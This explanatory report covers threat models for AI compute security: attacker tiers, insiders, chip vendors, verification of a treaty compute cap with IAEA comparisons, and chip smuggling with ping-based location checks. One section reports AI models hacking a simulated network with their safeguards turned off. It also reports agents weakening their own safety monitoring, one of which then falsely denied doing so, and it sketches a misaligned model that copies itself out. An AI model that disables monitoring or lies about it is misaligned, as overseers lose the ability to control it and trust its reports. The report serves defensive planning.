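Weaker attackers have little chance of compromising hardware in this way. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated it much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. But the experts thought attackers at every level could exploit AI developers' heavy dependence on open-source code. The SL5 draft responds to the hardware problem partly by avoiding reliance on a single supplier. For example, traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices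 from different suppliers, so that one bad supplier is not enough to expose it.

### Attackers that the scales miss or misplace

**The owner.** RAND's scale does not cover an owner who cheats. An owner with the skills of an OC2 hacker can work on a chip in private for months, while a foreign intelligence service might need an OC4 operation just to get physical access to it.

Ansari assumes that companies physically possess the hardware but expects them to rely mostly on software tricks. That expectation fits a firm that wants to avoid a licence fee and will cheat only if it thinks it can get away with it. But a firm whose most valuable product depends on breaking the rule could afford to hire a laboratory to attack the hardware. The owner's own government could also be an attacker. RAND assumes that the attacking state is foreign, but warns that companies will find it significantly harder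 to protect their weights where intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil.

**Insiders.** RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, but their abilities differ. A senior researcher may have little hacking skill but can already open the files. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. Ansari's tiers have no separate category for them.

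An insider labelled OC3 could also be working for a state. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired, all of which a state could use. Participants in a 20-expert workshop that informed the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. They were thinking of research ideas, which someone can give away in conversation, unlike a terabyte of weights. The SL5 draft requires people to work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, so a spy would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague.

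**The vendor and the verifier.** A buyer may also suspect the company that made the chip. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 accelerator, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

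Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that the chips had no kill switches or spyware either, and argued that building them in would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit.

The regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicion, and Nvidia's customers had no practical way to confirm the denial. Neither fact shows whether the suspicion was correct. A buyer can include the vendor in its threat model without settling that question, because the vendor writes the chip's built-in software and controls the keys that approve updates, and its government might be able to compel it to misuse them. An attack by this route would have an *m* close to zero.

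The dispute also affects the design of verification. The Chinese government can see a back door in a location check that the US government considers a safeguard, and its objection is stronger if the device can also switch the chip off. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative for this reason. A verifier that can withhold a licence can stop a rival's data centres, and so can anyone who steals the verifier's keys. Some researchers would require several governments to agree before a chip shuts down, but according to Ansari nobody has designed such a system in detail.

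### AI systems as attackers

In its scale, RAND assumes that skilled attacks need skilled people, who are scarce and expensive. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that such attacks are becoming less dependent on skilled people. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes attacks by OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had planted a weakness for the model to find in each of its earlier, easier networks, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

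Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

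The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. These conditions offer little reassurance, though, because AISI's network followed many of the practices that security experts recommend, and plenty of real networks don't.

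Measured by time and money, these attacks belong at the bottom of RAND's scale, since an OC1 attacker's $1,000 would pay for five runs at the median price. But RAND also defines OC1 by limited skill, and an amateur with this model would have far more skill than the definition allows. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay that calls for a national programme to reach SL5, predicts the same for less-resourced attackers in general. An amateur's main obstacle is getting a capable model without safeguards. Stealing a model's weights would remove that obstacle, because the thief could run the model without restrictions. Weak protection for one AI company's models could therefore make every other data centre less safe.

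AI helps attackers more with some tasks than others. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. Yet in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in the "elite" category. A model also can't give an amateur a chip laboratory, a spy in the building or influence over a factory. Because AI makes attackers more capable mainly in digital attacks, defences that depend on distance and physical isolation should lose less value than those that depend on the attacker's lack of skill.

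Operators may also have to defend a data centre against the AI it runs. Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the data centre. They expect the defences against states to help, but their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat.

Some evidence of the milder forms already exists. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, an ABC News report from October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that the agents might have been too persistent in carrying out their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The cases don't establish that either agent was trying to escape control. Still,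 a monitor that has been switched off can't detect an attack, whether a spy disabled it or an agent misread an instruction.

These agents fit badly into OC3 because RAND assumes that an insider has access but much less expertise than a professional hacking team. An AI agent with the skills AISI measured could have both access and expertise, and a company may run thousands of copies at once. Developers therefore need to prevent an agent from accessing the controls on it, even when that access would make its work easier.

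### Sabotage

An attacker may want to stop or corrupt a rival's AI work without stealing anything. RAND deliberately left such sabotage out of its 2024 security levels, but the SL5 draft covers protecting the integrity and availability of models and research. The draft's building requirements depend partly on whether the company is worried only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage.

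Saboteurs may attack parts of a data centre that a thief might ignore. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, warns that attackers can manipulate the control systems that data centres depend on. It also cites warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored groups are already establishing themselves in critical infrastructure networks to prepare for future attacks. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards, finds that physical and control systems become more important targets when the attacker is a state.

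An attacker can also damage a data centre from outside the site. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said that the attacks caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. These were general cloud facilities, but an AI cluster also depends on power, cooling and an intact building, and isolating its network or protecting its weights would not defend those against a drone strike.

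Some defences against theft make sabotage easier or its effects worse. At SL5, RAND gives security strong priority over availability, so engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. If a chip permanently disables itself when it detects tampering, a saboteur could try to trigger that response. If a verification scheme requires such chips, its designers need to limit how many a single false alarm or intruder can destroy.

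Quiet sabotage may be harder to deal with than a drone strike. An attacker who poisons training data or introduces small errors into calculations could waste months of work before anyone realised the fault was deliberate, because a model can also turn out disappointing for innocent reasons.

The table lists the main attackers by what they can do, where they start and what they want. One organisation may appear in several rows. For example, a state may own data centres, spy on its rivals and have influence over a chipmaker.

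| Attacker | Ability | Access at the start | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur or lone professional (OC1–OC2) | Days or weeks and up to $10,000; much more digital skill with a capable AI model | None | Opportunistic theft or disruption |
| Criminal group (OC3) | About ten professionals, months, up to $1 million | None | Theft for sale or extortion |
| Smuggler | Logistics and false paperwork; little technical skill | Chips in transit | Profit from forbidden sales |
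| Human insider | Anything from no hacking skill to a state's backing | Authorised use of files, machines or buildings | Money, grievance or spying |
| Company that owns the chips | Mostly software attacks; can hire a laboratory if the stakes are high | Full physical possession | Avoiding limits, fees or reports |
| State that controls the chips | Specialist laboratories, years of work, possible influence on chip design | Full physical possession, and control of the site | Breaking an agreement, secretly or openly |
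| Foreign state (OC4–OC5) | 100 to 1,000 people, $10 million to $1 billion; military force | None at first; can recruit insiders or compromise suppliers | Theft of models, or sabotage |
| Chip vendor or other supplier | Can alter a whole production run or issue updates | The design, the factory and the signing keys | Spying or remote control, perhaps under government orders |
| Verifier | Inspectors, monitoring devices and, in some proposals, an off-switch | Whatever the agreement grants | Stealing secrets or halting a rival's work |
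| Misaligned or compromised AI agent | Expert digital skills, many copies, no body | The permissions its developer gives it | Unclear; may weaken monitoring, sabotage research or copy itself out |

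## How is a threat model for compute security built, step by step?

A list of attackers doesn't tell an inspector how many chips to check or how soon to check them. Getting from one to the other takes seven steps:

1. State the rule and the harm it should prevent.
2. List the assets.
3. Choose the adversaries and state what access each one has.
4. State which people and components the defender trusts.
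5. Trace the routes by which the rule could fail.
6. Write an assurance that would close each route.
7. Give each assurance a quantity, a deadline and a probability of detection.

The list ends before the choice of a mechanism, which Heim advises leaving until last.

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organizes threat modeling around four questions: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. Steps 1 to 4 answer the first question, step 5 the second, and steps 6 and 7 the third. Reviewers answer the fourth. Engineers and officials often describe the same danger in different words, and the questions give them a common set of headings. They also allow for answers other than a new device, such as accepting a risk and recording why. But Shostack meant them to suit anything from crossing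 a busy street to planning a major life change, so a team can't use them to determine how many hidden chips matter.

In the hypothetical example used here, two rival states agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. One state, the prover, declares a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. The other, the verifier, has to check that the prover keeps to the cap.

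### The rule and the harm

To apply a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the two states have to agree on what counts as one run. Suppose the prover trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds another 2 × 10²⁴ six months later. If the treaty treats these as separate runs, a state can get around the cap by pausing training. The cap in this example therefore covers all the computation that went into a model.

The cap is also only a proxy for what the states fear. Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on FLOP may not reflect an aim such as preventing harmful capabilities, and that verifying compliance with it doesn't show whether it was the right limit. Ansari doubts that the same threshold in the EU's AI Act separates high-risk models from the rest.

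Naming the harm helps to set the deadline for detecting a training run. If the states fear what a model could do once it exists, the verifier has to discover the run before it finishes. That deadline applies to the two states here, because they want to stop the run. If each state mainly feared that the other would secretly get ahead, discovery a few weeks after the run might be enough, because the state could then resume its own training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed an inspection system that would catch a run within 30 days of its end, although he notes that a lower threshold and rolling inspections could catch it earlier.

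### Assets, adversaries and trust

The asset-centric method of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues adds detail to the second step. For each asset, the analyst records what an attacker could do to it, such as read it, change it or add to it. Some assets matter only because they protect others. For example, an encryption key is worthless by itself, but a thief who wants the personal data it protects has to read the key as well as the data.

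In the treaty case, the main asset is the computing time of 100,000 accelerators. The records of what each chip did, the keys that sign those records and the register of chips are valuable because they protect that computing time. A prover who wants to hide a run must be able to change the records or stop a chip from making them. A foreign thief wants to read the model weights and may not care about the records. The list of assets therefore needs to include what each attacker wants to do to each asset.

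Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also look for the minimum capabilities an attacker needs. For example, to plant a hidden trigger in an image classifier, an attacker must contribute some training data and later submit an image containing the trigger, but doesn't need to read or edit anyone else's data. A defender who only protected existing data from changes would miss this attack.

The main adversary is the prover's government, which has the resources of a leading state and full possession of the chips. For now, we assume that it is a covert adversary. It might order several companies to contribute a few chips each, so that an audit of any one company would find very little. Shavit proposes treating all the provers as one large prover and sampling from their combined stock. The verifier is an adversary too, since its inspectors might steal secrets.

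For the fourth step, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept a supplier's reputation, or a record of where a component came from, as a reason to trust the component. When the two sides are rivals, a reason may satisfy only one of them. Shavit's system, for example, relies on built-in software that the chipmaker signs. If the chipmaker is in the prover's country, the verifier has to consider that the chipmaker and prover might have colluded on a version that can switch off its own record-keeping, while a chipmaker in the verifier's country may lead the prover to suspect a back door. The threat model should therefore state which side accepts each assumption and which assurances fail if the assumption is wrong.

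### Tracing the routes as an attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. In the treaty case, the goal is to finish a run above 10²⁵ FLOP before the verifier can stop it:

- Use declared accelerators
  - Describe the run as other work
  - Leave the run out of the records
  - Declare one run as several smaller ones
- Use undeclared accelerators
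  - Hide them inside a declared data centre
  - Hide them at a separate site
  - Spread them over many small sites, or rent them abroad

These branches are alternatives, so blocking one leaves the others open. Within a branch, the attacker may have to complete several steps. For example, to leave a run out of the records, the prover has to free some chips, falsify what they report and explain the electricity they use. If the verifier has an independent 50% chance of catching each step, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Several mediocre checks on the same branch can therefore add up to a good one. This holds only if the checks are independent, though, and a single corrupt inspector might defeat all three.

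A tree records routes well but is a poor way to find them. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats(?)* points out that nothing in a tree prompts the analyst to think of another way to reach the goal. It also warns that people who set out to find the "high priority" threats may stop once they have found a few. Analysts should therefore finish looking for threats before they start ranking them.

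Nuclear inspectors' experience can suggest threats missing from the tree above. The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state might conceal a diversion of nuclear material, including dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another facility for the length of an inspection. The equivalents for compute would be dead chips in the racks and accelerators brought in from another site to replace missing ones. The tree includes neither, and a simple count of chips would not detect them.

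The IAEA's version of an attack tree is "acquisition path analysis". For each state, analysts work out the plausible sequences of steps that could yield enough material for one bomb. One path might start with used fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant, and end with conversion to metal at a hidden site. The analysts consider only what is technically possible, not whether the state wants to do it. Rivals negotiating over AI could use the same rule to discuss possible ways of cheating without accusing each other of planning to cheat.

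### How the IAEA made "timely" measurable

The standard safeguards agreement under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the IAEA to detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in a "timely" way, but doesn't define either term. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, describes how a group of technical experts worked on this for several years. They decided that they needed numbers for the quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 they proposed values for all four as provisional guidelines.

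A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb can't be excluded, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time allowed depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7–10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else. In an account from the early 1980s, the IAEA gave its sampling targets as a 90–95% chance of detection and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

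That account states that nobody can deduce such numbers from physics alone, and that policy has to play a part. Practicality also has to play a part, because a complete inventory of a plutonium processing plant often takes more than 7–10 days and stops production. Taking one every 7–10 days would leave no time to produce anything.

Cochran, writing in 2005, gives the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium as one month. He argues that this is longer than a prepared state would need to make a weapon's parts, but too short for diplomacy to stop the state, because even reporting from the IAEA to its board, and from the board to the UN Security Council, would take too long. He also cites an earlier report by his organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, which argued that the significant quantities for both materials are about eight times too high. If he is right,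 inspectors have worked with poor numbers for decades. But critics can test figures such as 8 kg and one month against evidence, which they could not do if the IAEA had only said "significant" and "timely".

### Setting quantities and deadlines

In the treaty case, the significant quantity is a model's worth of forbidden computation, 10²⁵ FLOP, and the equivalent of conversion time is how long the hidden run takes. Like the IAEA, the verifier should assume that everything else is ready, including the data and the code. If a cluster has *N* accelerators of speed *r*, and the prover secretly uses a fraction *f* of them at utilisation *u* (the share of their top speed that they achieve in practice), the time to reach a cap *C* is:

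*t* = *C* / (*f* × *N* × *r* × *u*)

At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. One per cent of the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reaches the cap in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

The verifier can't use all that time, because it has to leave room to respond. Suppose it takes 14 days to get from a first request for clarification to a pause of the cluster:

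| Share used secretly | Accelerators | Time to reach the cap | Latest day for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 289 days | Day 275 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 58 days | Day 44 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 days | Day 15 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 14.5 days | Within 12 hours |
| 100% | 100,000 | 2.9 days | Too late from the start |

A run that uses more than about 21% of the cluster finishes before a 14-day response could stop it, however quickly the verifier notices. The states would have to agree in advance that a large discrepancy triggers an immediate pause, before any questions are asked. The IAEA similarly distinguishes "abrupt" diversion, which takes a significant quantity at once, from "protracted" diversion, which takes a little at a time.

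The deadlines depend on the 40% figure. Shavit assumes that a cheat could use every operation the chips can perform, in which case 1% of the cluster would reach the cap in 116 days. A cautious verifier should base its deadlines on the best utilisation the prover could plausibly achieve.

**How many chips to inspect.** If 1% of the accelerators are doing secret work, the verifier needs to inspect 230 at random to have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If 10% are, it needs to inspect only 22. A run that uses more chips finishes sooner, which leaves less time for inspections, but it also requires fewer of them, and the two effects nearly cancel out. If no time were set aside for a response, the verifier would need about 0.8 inspections a day in either case. Shavit found the same in his system, where stretching a run over a longer period barely improved the cheat's chances of avoiding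 detection. With 14 days set aside for a response, two inspections a day would be enough for any share of the chips up to about 12%.

This is close to Shavit's estimate for a similar case. To catch a run of just under 10²⁵ FLOP among 100,000 chips with 90% probability, his system would need to inspect 771 chips a year. He expects an inspector to handle at least 1,000 a year, so one person could do the work. He estimates that catching runs of this size anywhere in a worldwide stock of 10 million faster chips would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

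These small numbers rest on the strong assumption that an inspected chip will reveal any secret work it has done. Whether a chip can do that against its owner's wishes depends on the mechanisms used. The treaty's wording also matters. If it bans only runs above the cap, a trace from the first 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the prover might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises only to catch runs of at least twice his threshold, and suggests setting the threshold at half the real limit to compensate. A treaty that requires the prover to declare all its work avoids this problem, because any trace of undeclared work proves a violation.

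Instead of sampling chips, the verifier might measure the cluster's total computation and compare it with what the prover declared. In a year, this cluster can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations, or 126 times the cap, so a 1% error is larger than the significant quantity. The IAEA had the same problem at plants that process nuclear material in bulk, where measurements were also uncertain by around 1%. At a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, it had to raise its goal to as much as five significant quantities.

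If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, and the verifier accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, a prover who takes 1% of the cluster would set off the alarm only 26% of the time. The hidden share would have to be about 2.9% for a single test to have a 90% chance of detecting it, and a prover using that share would reach the cap in 99 days. Repeated measurements help if the errors are random but not if the meter always reads low.

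Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would give an honest prover a 46% chance of at least one accusation a year. The IAEA says its actual rate is far below 5% because it follows up each anomaly to rule out innocent causes. The 14 days would also have to include time for this follow-up.

**The finished assurances.** Someone still has to decide how slow a hidden run can be before it stops mattering. If the states choose 289 days, they can ignore groups of fewer than 1,000 accelerators, and the requirements look like this:

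| Assurance | Quantity | Deadline | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared accelerators do no undeclared work | 1,000 accelerators | Day 275 for 1,000; day 15 for 10,000 | 90% |
| Declared work is what the prover says it is | Work equal to 1,000 accelerators | The same | 90% |
| No declared model exceeds the cap, counting all its stages | 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 days before the total reaches the cap | 90% |
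| The prover has no undeclared accelerators able to reach the cap | 1,000 accelerators, at one site or many | Day 275 from first use for 1,000; sooner for more | 90% |

The prover could still use 900 accelerators on one route and 900 on another, and pass both checks. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would halve the threshold for each check. They apply this remedy at every level of their framework, so a scheme with four checks would allow only a quarter of the cap on each. One per cent of the cluster reaches that amount in 72 days. The IAEA rejected the nuclear equivalent of this remedy because it thought that taking a little from many facilities would be unattractive and risky for a state, and that guarding against it would require politically unacceptable inspections.

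### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Several proposals treat the IAEA as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a "vital role model" and credits it with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities. The IAEA's method of setting quantities and deadlines transfers well to compute, but four differences affect the numbers.

The computation needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and engineering skill and changes slowly. If the computation needed halved every year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years, and 1% of the cluster could do that in 36 days. A compute cap therefore needs a date for its next review. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They suggest verification should concentrate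 on the newest capabilities, giving governments time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

An inventory can detect stolen plutonium because the material is missing, but an accelerator used for a secret run is still in its rack afterward. An annual count, which is adequate for some kinds of uranium, would not show how accelerators were used during the past year, so the verifier needs records made while they were running.

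Late detection is also less useful for AI than for nuclear programs. The IAEA's board can call on a state to return materials and equipment. But as Shavit points out, someone can copy a finished model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Finding a forbidden model the day after training may therefore be little better than finding it a year later.

Small facilities are also harder to ignore. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers excluding data centres that have too few chips for a large run, but warns that progress in distributed training may let many small clusters work together. The IAEA could dismiss splitting as unattractive partly because it needs the cooperation of many plants and their staff, but joining clusters over a network with software might need far fewer people.

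An AI treaty between rivals would also differ politically from the IAEA's system. Most IAEA inspections are in states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. Two rivals with large AI industries would be more like the United States and the Soviet Union, which checked each other's arsenals directly. Shavit gives the example of Russia allowing random American inspections of its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. An AI treaty could use the IAEA's method to set its numbers and base its inspection rights on arms control agreements.

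### Changing one assumption at a time

If the cap falls to 10²⁴ FLOP, a run reaches it in a tenth of the time. That is 29 days on one per cent of the cluster and seven hours on the whole cluster. A 14-day response works only if the prover uses less than about 2% of the cluster. To keep the 289-day limit, the verifier has to look for groups of 100 accelerators instead of 1,000, which makes hidden sites much harder to find. The verifier also has to inspect more chips. In Shavit's calculations, an owner of 100,000 chips needs about 3,000 inspections a year for a threshold of 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 24,300 for one of 3.14 × 10²³. If the verifier's budget stays the same, a lower cap is therefore less likely to be enforced.

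**A fine-tuning run.** Suppose the danger comes from a developer fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it a little further, perhaps to help with weapons. If this takes 10²³ FLOP, ten accelerators could do it in 289 days and the whole cluster in 42 minutes. No realistic programme of chip inspections could work that quickly, and Shavit leaves small-scale training and fine-tuning outside his system.

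The threat model has to be rebuilt from the list of assets, because the scarce item is now the model that the attacker starts from. The main assurance becomes that no copy of these weights exists outside the declared systems. The significant quantity is one copy, and the deadline is the time it takes to send that copy out of the building. This treaty counts all the computation behind a model, which would catch fine-tuning only if the original model was already close to the cap.

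**An adversary willing to be caught.** A prover who accepts being caught can use all 100,000 accelerators and finish the run in 2.9 days. The verifier would probably notice almost at once, especially if the prover expelled the inspectors, but raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% would not help. The states need to slow, prevent or deter the run. To guarantee 30 days' warning at 40% utilisation, the treaty would have to limit each state to about 9,600 accelerators of this speed. Prevention would require devices that block the run, which have the political difficulties of an off-switch, and deterrence would require a sufficiently severe penalty.

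The IAEA relied on a similar judgement about motives. In the early 1980s, it considered abrupt diversion less likely than protracted diversion, partly because a state that wanted to break out openly could leave the treaty with three months' notice. An AI treaty could also include a notice period, but three months is more than 30 times as long as this run.

### Who should write the model, and what to publish

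Engineers can calculate the time to reach a cap, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk a country should accept. The IAEA's experts proposed values and left the agency to adopt them. A similar split would suit compute, with engineers producing a table like the ones above and governments choosing which row to adopt. Data centre operators should also take part, since they know which checks would disrupt the work.

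Rival states can't write the whole threat model together. Shostack advises a team to specify whose perspective it is taking, and rivals' perspectives conflict. A state that shared its full attack tree would reveal how it thinks it could be deceived, and perhaps how it would deceive others. Each side could instead write a private model and then negotiate a shared document containing the rule, the assurances and their numbers.

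For the review, the Shostack + Friends Blog suggests testing whether different people rank the same threats the same way, and whether one person's rankings stay consistent over time. Two teams could work through the treaty case separately. If one looked for 1,000 hidden accelerators and the other for 100, they would have to find the assumption on which they differ. The reviewers should also include people who try to break the proposed mechanisms. Baker and colleagues suggest companies, intelligence agencies or a public contest for this, but specialists are scarce. One academic they interviewed put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones.

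Attackers as well as reviewers can read a published threat model. But deterrence depends on some publicity. IAEA safeguards, for example, have to be effective and also look effective to a state considering diversion. The IAEA publishes its significant quantities, conversion times and general methods, but keeps its approach to each state and its yearly inspection plans internal. Random sampling makes this division easier, because a prover who knows that inspectors will examine two chips a day gains very little without knowing which two.

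The IAEA has sometimes been more open than this. Its early-1980s account disclosed that in 1981 it did only about 54% of the routine inspection work it had planned with treaty members. This figure was useful both to any state thinking of cheating and to the governments that set the agency's budget. Baker and colleagues were more cautious, leaving problems that affect whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work off their list of unsolved problems, partly because their research was unclassified.

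It would make sense for the two rivals to publish the rule, quantities, deadlines and target probabilities, and to show the trust assumptions and test results to reviewers from both sides. The attack tree for each site and the choice of chips to inspect should stay secret, as should fixable weaknesses until engineers have fixed them. Hiding a basic limit, such as a meter's 1% error, achieves less because the prover has the meter in its own building and can probably measure the error itself.

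## Does checking the location of chips answer the threat of smuggling?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have kept bringing them in. Smugglers can break the rule by moving a chip without opening it. Checking where chips are seems like a natural answer, and Congress is close to requiring it.

### How the chips get to China

An AI chip may be sold several times before anyone uses it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, and others through distributors or server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. The distributors usually sell to resellers, most of them small firms spread around the world. Nvidia and the server builders must investigate warning signs about a buyer, but they aren't liable for what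 happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips.

The simplest scheme uses a shell company, as Grunewald described in Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. For example, a company in Malaysia might import the chips legally, relabel them, ship them to China and then disappear. A shipment might contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

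Some of this trade leaves public traces. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, an investigation for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million. The chips were inside much larger contracts, and the suppliers were uncredentialed companies.
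- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, brought in $4.6 billion of it from 2022 to 2025. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The Megaspeed case involves by far the most money but has the least proof of a violation. Importing chips into Southeast Asia isn't smuggling, so the case depends on who owns and uses them afterwards.

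Prosecutors have also described how smugglers deal with inspectors. In 2026 the US government charged three men connected with Super Micro with conspiring to send chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men replaced servers they had already shipped with dummies bearing copied manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm while the inspectors were there.

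Nvidia's public position has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports.

### How many chips

At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, Kondi's 50 shipments would have held roughly 450 chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) puts the total smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 together at over 450,000 advanced chips, about a thousand times as many. That would be enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Tavenner credits the figure only to "one estimate". Researchers at Epoch AI and at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have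 built statistical models to estimate the total.

Such models have to start from discovered cases. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, says the hidden share could be 50% or 90%, in which case the true total would be twice or ten times the known amount. The figure of 450,000 is therefore enough to show that the problem is large, but it is a poor baseline, because enforcement could cut smuggling in half and nobody could tell from the estimates.

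### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Satellite positioning doesn't suit this job, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended measuring how quickly a chip answers a message. The method, called ping-based location verification, works like this:

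1. Each chip holds a unique secret key, and the verifier has the matching public key.
2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it straight back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from whoever holds that key, and records the time taken.
5. The verifier turns the time into a maximum distance, repeats the test from other servers, and compares the result with the address on record for the chip.

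Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes *t* milliseconds to travel from a server to a chip and back, the chip is at most 100 × *t* km from the server. A reply in 5 ms puts the chip within 500 km. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Network congestion also only adds delay, so the verifier can repeat the ping and keep the fastest reply.

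Whether added delay helps a smuggler depends on the rule. If a chip must prove that it is near its registered address, a slow reply fails the test. But if the regulator acts only on proof that a chip is in China, delay works very well, because a reply that takes 30 ms could have come from anywhere within 3,000 km.

The method is weaker near a border. Vietnam is one of the countries on Kondi's smuggling routes, and Hanoi is about 140 km from China. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within roughly 1.4 ms to confirm that a chip was on the Vietnamese side of the border. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Tavenner works, estimates that ping checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not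 to tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

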